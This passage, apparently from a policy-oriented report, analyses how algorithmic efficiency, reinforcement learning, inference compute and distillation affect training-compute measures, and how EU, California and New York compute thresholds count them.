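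Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. But when both changed, they measured an improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, which is less than the 44 times that independence would imply (12.0 multiplied by 3.7). As in the MIT experiments on separate components, multiplying individual gains appears to exaggerate the total.

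The choice of benchmark also matters. Models trained on the Pile scored much lower than those trained on the older OpenWebText, although the Pile is far larger and includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code. Much of that material was little help because the test questions were mostly in ordinary English prose. A programming benchmark could well have ranked the collections differently.

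The advantage of data over model design may shrink at larger scale. A small model has limited capacity, so careful data selection helps it a great deal. A large model needs so much text that strict filtering would mean training on the same pages dozens of times. Patel and Han note that a larger collection of lower average quality then works better. Several improvements to model design matter mainly in large runs, where they keep training stable. The experiments show that data alone can change the value of a FLOP by a factor of about 10 in small models, but they don't establish the factor for frontier models.

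### Magic's comparison with open models

Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports a much larger difference between whole training recipes. Magic, which develops AI for programming, says it matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the compute. Its training run used roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about half as much as GPT-3, and cost about $0.5 million.

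Magic trained models at several budgets, measured their loss in bits per byte on text it had kept out of training, and fitted a curve. For each rival, it found the point where its own curve reached the rival's loss and compared the compute. The multipliers varied widely:

| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private computer code | 29 | 48 | 31 | 47 |
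| Recent research papers | 24 | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Reasoning on mathematics problems | 72 | 127 | 58 | 15 |
| Computer science papers only | 62 | 120 | 108 | 69 |
| Mathematics papers only | 12 | 21 | 16 | 22 |

In the three main tests, the multiplier ranges from 15 to 127. Both extremes come from the same text, the reasoning on mathematics problems, but with different comparison models. With V4 Pro as the comparison model, the multiplier ranges from 21 to 127 depending on the text. A single figure such as 50 therefore applies to one pair of models on one kind of text, and effective compute calculated from it for other purposes could be several times too high or too low.

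Flat loss curves make these multipliers sensitive to small measurement errors. On private code, Magic's loss fell only from 0.202 to 0.194 with ten times as much compute. At that slope, a difference of 0.002 in a competing model's measured loss changes the multiplier by a factor of about 1.8.

Magic is reporting on its own work and has a commercial interest in the result. As precautions, it removed test documents that shared a 96-character passage with its training text, and it asked another company, Fireworks, to check the rivals' scores. But Magic chose the tests, and it deliberately built its training data around programming and AI research. The mathematical reasoning in the test came from Kimi K3, so a model that had learned from similar AI-written text would have an advantage there.

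If the rival models' developers overtrained them to make them cheaper to run, part of the measured gap reflects that choice rather than a worse method. Some rivals also used recipes that were no longer the best available. Moonshot claims a 2.5-fold gain for Kimi K3 over K2, which would reduce Magic's lead in the main tests from 31–58 times over K2 to 12–23 times over K3. That would still support the ">10x" in Magic's title.

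Magic attributes its progress to the multiplied effects of tens of changes in architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. It does not report how much each one contributed, so an outsider can't tell how much of the gain comes from architecture.

DeepSeek's next model after V4 Pro has a third of V4 Pro's total parameters and a quarter of its active ones. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the new model's pretrained version matches V4 Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and programming. DeepSeek attributes part of this to better training data.

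The saving in training compute is probably smaller than a factor of four. V4.1-Flash was trained on 45 trillion tokens and uses up to 16 billion active parameters, so its training took about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP if every token passed through the whole network. Magic's figures imply roughly 8 × 10^24 FLOP for V4 Pro, so V4.1-Flash may have needed about half as much.

### How much compute explains across many models

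Individual pairs can mislead, because people tend to notice the most striking ones. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for patterns across 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They asked how much of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores came from compute, from progress shared by the whole field, and from advantages held by particular developers. Their regression has the form

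ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score corrected for guessing, and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, so compute can have a steady effect on it even as scores approach 100%. The estimated β is 0.79, so ten times more compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

Dividing any other effect by β and raising 10 to that power converts the effect into a compute-equivalent gain. The shared progress between the first and last periods was 0.692, so its compute-equivalent gain was 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5.

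Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% among ten major developers. Some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than the small developers used as a baseline. Efficiency also differed between models from the same developer, by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles after allowing for release date. On a mathematics benchmark, that factor was 186.

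At the frontier, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance differences to compute. The best model in the first period was Llama 2 70B, with a corrected score of 30.2%, and the best in the last was GPT-4.5, with 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. More compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and developer advantages 0.3, while the remainder specific to GPT-4.5, which these factors don't explain, subtracted 1.3. GPT-4.5 was the best model in the data even though it scored lower than would normally be expected from its enormous compute budget.

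These results are compatible because compute varied so widely. The budget of the leading model grew about 5,000-fold, which outweighed even a 61-fold difference in efficiency. Between two models with similar budgets, the same difference in efficiency can determine which is better. The results are good evidence that a developer with little compute was unlikely to lead the field in those years, and they support using compute to identify likely frontier models.

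The study's main weakness is that it relies on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, because OpenAI has not published the figure. If the true figure were ten times smaller, compute would account for 2.1 of the 2.5 points instead of 2.9. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the models whose compute estimates came from this source, and still found that compute was the main cause of progress at the frontier.

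The assumption that compute has the same effect at every scale matters more. In an analysis of only the 61 larger models from major developers, β fell to 0.47. With that value, compute accounts for 1.7 points of the rise from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, or about 70%. Compute is still the largest cause, but the estimate of shared progress grows from 7.5-fold to about 50-fold. The study's ranking of the causes is therefore more reliable than its estimate of any efficiency gain.

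The estimated efficiency advantages of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI over small developers are only slightly larger than their standard errors, so the data can't establish that these companies were more efficient. Many of the 809 models are also versions of the same base models with further training, but they are counted as having the same compute. Some of the variation attributed to particular models may come from this further training.

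Below the frontier, efficiency mattered much more. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to reach a corrected score of 15% took about 10^23.1 FLOP to train. A later model from Nvidia reached 18% with 10^21.4 FLOP, about 50 times less. With small developers included, the reduction was about 8,000-fold. A large compute budget therefore helped predict who would reach a new level of ability first, but was much less useful for predicting who could reach the same level later.

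The study left out ten reasoning models, which use extra compute while answering. When they were included, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, although compute remained the largest factor.

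## Later training, longer answers and distillation

Most of the comparisons so far concern pretraining. After pretraining, developers train a model further with reinforcement learning and let it compute for longer when it answers. Both can raise its scores a lot without changing its pretraining loss. A small model can also learn from a large model's output, and its own operation count then leaves out much of the computation behind its abilities.

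### How reinforcement learning works

A pretrained model only continues text. Developers usually fine-tune it on example answers so that it responds to questions, then train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. A program can check whether an attempt succeeded by comparing the final answer with the known one in mathematics, or by running the code in programming.

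Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a common version. The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, 16 in their main experiments, and each attempt i receives a reward r_i. The training program then calculates how far each one is above or below the group's average:

advantage_i = (r_i − mean reward) / standard deviation

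Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1 and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the best problems are ones it solves some of the time.

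Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of later training because developers measure it before reinforcement learning starts. Two models built from the same pretrained network have the same pretraining loss, whatever training came afterwards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI says that letting a model reason before it predicts doesn't reduce perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss.

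A model can get better at long tasks without getting better at predicting ordinary text. If it gets each of 50 steps right 98% of the time and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result, it succeeds 36% of the time. If it learns to catch and correct three quarters of its mistakes, the error rate per step falls to 0.5% and the success rate rises to 78%. Reinforcement learning encourages this kind of checking because attempts that include it succeed more often.

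Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills or makes existing ones more reliable. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the question with chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained small transformers on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves that the model had given a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model preferred.

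The chance of solving a puzzle on the first attempt rose substantially in every run, but the larger models' chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed and sometimes fell. Much of the larger models' gain therefore came from more reliably solving puzzles they could already solve occasionally.

### Equal loss and unequal scores

In December 2026 Anthropic published its models' pretraining losses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a response to OpenAI's proposal to use loss as a limit on AI development, Jared Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and a lead author of the 2020 scaling study. The figures below come from a Chinese news report on his article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

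| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased Anthropic model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
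| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Each company measured loss on its own text, so the Claude losses can't be compared with OpenAI's. AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The online note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that Anthropic uses the same statistical method as Epoch but combines internal and external benchmarks. Both indexes put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, but AECI gives Fable 5.2 a higher score than any model has in Epoch's index. Anthropic also tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, so comparisons within one company are safer than comparisons between the two.

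From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. In the LLaMA and Qwen2.5-Coder families described earlier, ten times more training compute came with roughly 13 to 18 more ECI points. At that rate, 22 points would take about 17 to 50 times more pretraining compute. The conversion is crude because those families are small, older models and the two indexes are not identical, but it suggests that a count of pretraining operations can fail to account for large gains in capability.

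GPT-4.5 is the reverse case. Its loss was clearly lower than o3's, but it scored 12 points lower, so ranking the two models by loss would have put them in the wrong order.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2026. Fable 5.1 gained 4.7 points over Fable 5 with almost no change in loss, and Fable 5.2 gained another 4.8 points with a much larger change. Opus 5.5 outscored the unreleased August model despite its higher loss.

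Kaplan attributes the large gains at nearly constant loss to reinforcement learning, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also credits it with much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. The table can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other changes, such as better example answers in fine-tuning. Unlike GPT-4o, o1 and o3 also reason at length before answering, so part of their advantage comes from the extra compute they use to answer.

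The timing of progress supports Kaplan's explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and the leading companies turned to reinforcement learning. According to a late 2026 comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic's speedup came later because the company started large-scale reinforcement learning later. Others attribute it to AI coding agents speeding up the company's research, and the dates alone don't show which explanation is right.

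### How much compute the stage takes

Reinforcement learning divides its compute differently from pretraining. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) lists three uses: generating attempts, scoring them and updating the model. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes 6. Many recipes also run the token through a reference copy of the model, which adds 2 more. The total of 10 matches a formula in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). By that formula, each such token takes five thirds as much compute as a pretraining token.

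Take the dense model with 100 billion parameters from the opening example, which needed 6 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining. If it makes 16 attempts at each of a million problems and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, it produces 1.6 × 10^11 tokens, and the stage takes

10 × 10^11 × (1.6 × 10^11) = 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP

That is less than 3% of pretraining compute. If each attempt runs to a million tokens, as it might for an agent working on a large program, the stage takes 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over twice as much as pretraining. So task length can matter more than the number of problems.

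Published figures from 2025 are mostly near the lower end. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, used 100,000 hours of chip time for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3 and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. Starting from R1-Zero's share, a tenfold increase would bring reinforcement learning to 37.5% of pretraining compute, and a second would bring it to 375%.

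Outsiders know little about how the leading companies divided their compute in 2026, and research on small models has not settled which division is best. In the chess experiments, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) instead found that the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls, and that pretraining should receive the largest share.

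### How the returns diminish

Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so researchers often fit the results of reinforcement learning with an S-shaped curve. Khatri and colleagues use

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before the stage begins, C is the compute used in the stage, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A fit to the first 50,000 chip hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours.

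*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted the same kind of curve to a model trained on mathematics problems. On MATH500, a selection of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, B was 0.54 and the midpoint was about 4,200 chip hours. Ten times that compute would give 78% of the possible gain, and a hundred times would give 92%. The ceiling is uncertain because its fitted value was 100%, and a straight line against the logarithm of compute described the data almost as well. The straight line for LiveCodeBench, a programming test, was less than half as steep, so the mathematics training carried over only partly.

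Better methods can raise the performance ceiling as well as speed up learning. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise numbers in the model's final layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. If both estimates are right, the older version could not reach 0.60 with any amount of compute, so the compute-equivalent gain at that score has no finite value. They also found that some methods led at small compute budgets but fell behind at large ones, as Tay and colleagues found for architectures.

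Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning is inherently wasteful. Late in pretraining, each token gives the model about 3 bits of information. In reinforcement learning, a task marked only right or wrong gives at most one bit per attempt, and an attempt may run to 10,000 tokens or even a million. The essay concludes that the amount a model can learn per unit of compute is lower than in pretraining by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

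These are upper limits on information, and the essay acknowledges that some bits are more valuable than others. Learning whether a proof is correct may be far more useful than learning the exact wording of a web comment. A constant inefficiency also shifts the curve of score against compute without flattening it. Returns get worse during training only if the information per token keeps falling, for example because attempts grow longer. The essay's best guess is that the inefficiency reduces breadth, so models improve greatly at the tasks developers chose and less at everything else.

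### Compute spent on answering

Inference compute is the number of operations a model uses to answer, again about 2 per active parameter for each token it writes. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, uses about 3.7 × 10^13 FLOP for an answer of 500 tokens. If it first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP, about 40 times as much, although its training compute is the same.

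Reasoning helps because the network does a fixed amount of work per token. It can spread a hard problem over thousands of passes by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. According to Oxford AIGI, the first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per task in one of its test suites. The model succeeded on half the tasks in that suite that take a person about an hour and a half.

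Repeated attempts are another way to use compute. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 16 succeeds is 1 − 0.8^16, or 97%. To benefit from this, the user needs a way to recognise the right answer. Running tests can do this for code but not for a history essay. Real attempts also tend to share mistakes, so the actual gain is usually smaller.

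When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it reported that the model solved 74% of that year's AIME problems with one attempt at each, and 83% when it gave the most common answer from 64 attempts. With 1,000 attempts and a trained scoring program to choose among them, it solved 93%. Going from one attempt to 64 took 64 times as much compute and reduced the share of unsolved problems from 26% to 17%. Going from 64 to 1,000 also introduced a better way of choosing the answer, so that gain can't be credited to compute alone.

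Tools make compute even harder to count. A model can search the web, run a program or use a calculator, and the result becomes part of the text it continues from. An exact calculation that would take many tokens of error-prone reasoning then takes one short request. Neither the model's training compute nor its inference compute includes the operations the tool performs.

Models also differ in how much they gain from extra output. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 per year after that. The ECI and METR's capability index show no matching acceleration. According to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR researchers later suggested, in a note of 5 December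 2026, that differences in the gain from extra output might explain this.

The METR note proposes that a benchmark score depends on the quality of the pretrained model and on its skill at using more output tokens. On this account, OpenAI's models improved mainly at using more output tokens before 2026, which raised their scores while the loss stayed nearly flat. If pretraining quality has since become the main source of progress, the loss can fall quickly while scores rise at about the old rate. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports. Scoring each model at several fixed output lengths could test it by showing whether the newer models gain more at short lengths.

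### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a small model (the student) trains on the output of a larger one (the teacher). The student may learn from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, or from text the teacher writes. Developers of reasoning models often use the second method, because a written solution contains every step as well as the final answer.

Distillation avoids much of the waste in reinforcement learning. Suppose a teacher found a 10,000-token solution after many failed attempts. A student learning by trial and error would get at most one bit of information from each attempt. If it trains on the finished solution instead, it gets a training signal from every token and doesn't have to repeat the failures.

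DeepSeek compared the two approaches in its 2025 paper on R1, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after large-scale reinforcement learning and 72.6% after training on R1's written solutions. This shows that a developer with access to a strong teacher model can get a better small model than one who starts from the same network and relies on reinforcement learning. It doesn't prove that imitation is the better method in general, because R1 was far stronger than the model trained on its solutions.

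The student's operation count leaves out the teacher's compute. For example, a dense student with 8 billion parameters might pretrain on 15 trillion tokens and then train on 800,000 solutions written by a teacher the size of DeepSeek-V3. At 10,000 tokens each, the solutions total 8 billion tokens.

| Work | FLOP | Part of the student's own count |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the student | 7.2 × 10^23 | yes |
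| Training the student on the solutions | 3.8 × 10^20 | yes |
| Writing the solutions | 5.9 × 10^20 | no |
| Pretraining the teacher | 3.3 × 10^24 | no |

Distillation adds only about 0.05% to the student's own compute, which stays near 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Including the teacher's compute raises the total to about 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, more than five times as much, even without the teacher's reinforcement learning.

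The appropriate total depends on the question. The larger one measures all the compute it took to produce the student's abilities from scratch. But if a teacher has a hundred students, adding its full training compute to each student's total counts the same operations a hundred times. The smaller total, plus the cost of buying or generating the solutions, is better for estimating how cheaply a new developer could build such a model. Anyone writing legal rules on how to count these stages faces the same choice.

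### Why base models and compute still matter

However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI's major results in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76, well below the 0.90 of o1 and o3. Raschka reads OpenAI's figures as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued.

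The chess experiments give this view its best support. Shen and colleagues tested 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and compared models after equal amounts of reinforcement learning. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher afterwards, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99 in absolute value. The correlation was strongest at the largest amounts of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during this stage.

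The same pattern appeared in mathematics when reinforcement learning started from 14 different points in the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model. Both sets of experiments used small models and narrow tasks. Within those limits, the results suggest that later training multiplies the advantage of a good pretrained model.

Larger models also seem to make better use of later training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated, reports that in experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters surpassed the 8-billion-parameter dense model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This comparison excludes any extra compute used to pretrain the larger model.

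This makes the ranking of GPT-4.5 and o3 less surprising. The relationship between loss and final ability holds when models receive similar later training, and those two did not. Applying o3's later training to GPT-4.5's pretrained network would probably have produced a better model than either, though at a much higher cost per answer.

The counter-view is stronger for pretraining quality than for pretraining compute, since better data and architecture also lower the loss. 凤凰网 quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan nevertheless calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, AI-written training data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. Much of that compute is used outside any one model's final training run.

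A model trained by distillation depends on the compute that went into its teacher, but its developer doesn't need to own that much compute, because another organisation can train the teacher. Once a strong model is free to download, anyone with enough hardware to run it can use it as a teacher.

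## What compute thresholds in law catch and miss

Several laws attach duties to models trained with more than a fixed number of operations. The laws differ in what that number is, which stages of training count towards it, and who can change it later.

### The thresholds and their counting rules

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What counts | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10^23, as an indication | same as the next row | European Commission, in its guidelines |
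| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | pretraining, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other work that improves the model before release | European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | the Legislature |
| New York, bill as passed in June 2025 | 10^26, with compute costing over $100 million | a separate rule covers distilled models | the Legislature |
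| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | not specified | the Secretary of Commerce |

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and secure the model. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a model trained with more than 10^23 operations generally counts as general-purpose, with lighter duties, if it can produce language, or images or video from text.

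California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law provides no way to designate a model below that threshold as a frontier model. The California Department of Technology must make recommendations on updating the definition every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027 (California Department of Technology, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*), but only the Legislature can adopt them.

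Earlier versions of the bill were more flexible. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments made in response to opponents removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition and excluded all models below the compute threshold. SB 1047, a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set new thresholds by regulation, as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows.

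New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify* that California's SB 53 inspired both. New York's governor signed its bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The 2023 federal order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had also set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

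The rules for which compute counts can matter as much as the threshold itself. The dense model with 100 billion parameters in the earlier example took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, which is below the European threshold. If its reinforcement learning consists of very long tasks and takes another 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the total is 2.2 × 10^25, more than twice the threshold.

Synthetic data can have a similar effect. Suppose a student model with 8 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens generated by a teacher the size of DeepSeek-V3. Training the student takes 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and generating the training text takes 7.4 × 10^23. The European count includes both. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue that only the first figure counts. Neither law clearly counts the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to pretrain the teacher.

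New York's June 2025 bill would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model, regardless of how many operations its own training used, if its compute cost more than $5 million. Magic, which reported large efficiency gains over open models, paid about $0.5 million for 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. At that price, training the 8-billion-parameter student would cost about $1.5 million, so the bill would not have covered it even if its teacher were a frontier model.

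Lawmakers also need a rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Under the European guidelines, such a company generally takes on a provider's duties if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took only 3.75% of pretraining compute, but a stage ten times longer would exceed a third. In California, a company is a frontier developer only if it "has used, or intends to use" enough compute itself. That wording seems to exclude a startup that fine-tunes another company's frontier model.

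### The case for a compute threshold

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that compute is the best available measure for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a regulator's attention. They say that it tends to rise with capability and risk, that developers can calculate it easily, and that outsiders such as cloud providers can help verify it. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods usually gets a weaker model.

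Another advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts, from the planned number of parameters and tokens, whereas a benchmark can only measure a model that already exists. SB 53 relies on such estimates, since its definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has begun training a frontier model and intends to use enough compute to meet the threshold. When the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definition, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

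Compute is also closely linked to cost, so a threshold can spare small developers without a separate test of their size. At the price Magic paid, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $30 million and one of 10^26 about $300 million. Few universities or new companies can spend that on one model. These figures leave out failed runs, staff and experiments, so building such a model costs considerably more.

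Parameter counts and benchmark scores also have problems as alternatives to compute thresholds. Gopher would have looked four times as significant as Chinchilla by parameter count, although Chinchilla was better and used about the same compute. Developers can tune models to benchmarks, and they could train a model to score badly on a test that triggers legal duties.

Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to trigger notification and closer study, and tests of the model to inform what happens next. They do not think compute should determine which safeguards a model needs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which the Institute for Law and AI published in 2025, takes the same view and calls thresholds one of the best options available. Heim co-wrote both papers, so the second is not independent support for the first.

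*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts the governor had convened, was more critical. It said compute alone was not the best basis for a definition, because training needs keep changing and compute does not reflect how people use a model. But it accepted compute as an "initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny", according to the news article *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*.

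If a compute threshold catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because the regulator may never examine it. The argument for using compute as a first filter is strongest when the threshold is low and the duties it triggers are light. It is weaker for SB 53, because the law's threshold is ten times Europe's and it has no other way to cover a model.

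### The case against

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. She therefore concludes that the thresholds then in use were shortsighted and likely to fail.

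Much of Hooker's evidence consists of small models that outperform larger ones. For example, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperformed Falcon-180B, which had over 20 times as many parameters. By the 6 × N × D rule, training took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Both are below every threshold except Europe's indicative 10^23, so the comparison shows that compute can rank models wrongly but does not show a legal threshold failing.

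DeepSeek-V3 is below the European compute threshold and Llama 3.1 405B is above it, but DeepSeek-V3 was clearly better at mathematics and programming. A European regulator relying on the threshold alone would have examined Llama and not DeepSeek-V3.

The European law does not rely on the compute threshold alone, since the Commission can also designate a model below it. But the Commission must first notice the model, and developers do not have to notify it of models below the threshold. California's law has no equivalent power to designate models.

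Hooker also argues that counting operations is harder than it looks. A developer can improve a model by distilling a larger one or by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and a rule has to specify whether those operations count. The European recital on synthetic data and California's clause on reinforcement learning address part of this problem, but neither counts the inference compute a model uses after release.

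In 2024, no released model met the US order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which Hooker took as a sign that governments cared more about hypothetical future risks than about the harms of existing systems. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarizes the report's finding that the largest training runs probably passed that threshold in 2025. The threshold no longer applies only to hypothetical models, but Hooker's complaint that it ignores harm from smaller systems still holds.

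Cohere's lab also published a policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, based on the essay. Hooker recommends thresholds that change as the field does, and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. Cohere sells language models and would benefit from lighter rules, but that doesn't affect whether the examples are right. Newsom raised a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 but much lighter duties.

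Hooker disagrees with Heim and Koessler less about the facts than about what a threshold is for. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy and that regulators will need to update the threshold. Their case depends on governments making those updates and using the threshold as a filter, while Hooker doubts that any single fixed number can work.

### How a fixed threshold ages

If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every T months, the time for a tenfold fall is

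T × log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 × T months

With the central estimate of 8 months, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 after about 27 months. Other estimates of progress give very different answers:

| Estimate | Compute needed halves every | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, central | 8 months | 27 months |
| Same study, fast end of the range | 2 months | 7 months |
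| Same study, slow end of the range | 22 months | 73 months |
| Gundlach, small models with the same data | 17.7 months | 59 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, models that set records | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| Scher, catch-up | 2.8 months | 9 months |

President Biden signed the federal order in October 2023, a little over 37 months before December 2026. At the central rate, the compute needed for the same capability would have fallen about 25-fold in that time, so a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would need about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. At the slow end of the range, it would need about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. At the fast end, the run would cost less than $1,000 at Magic's price, which is another reason to doubt the fastest rates.

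Most of these estimates, including the central one, cover pretraining or only part of later training. At Scher's catch-up rate, SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations would have fallen behind by a factor of ten in mid-2026, nine months after Newsom signed the bill. At the central estimate's rate, that would happen in December 2027.

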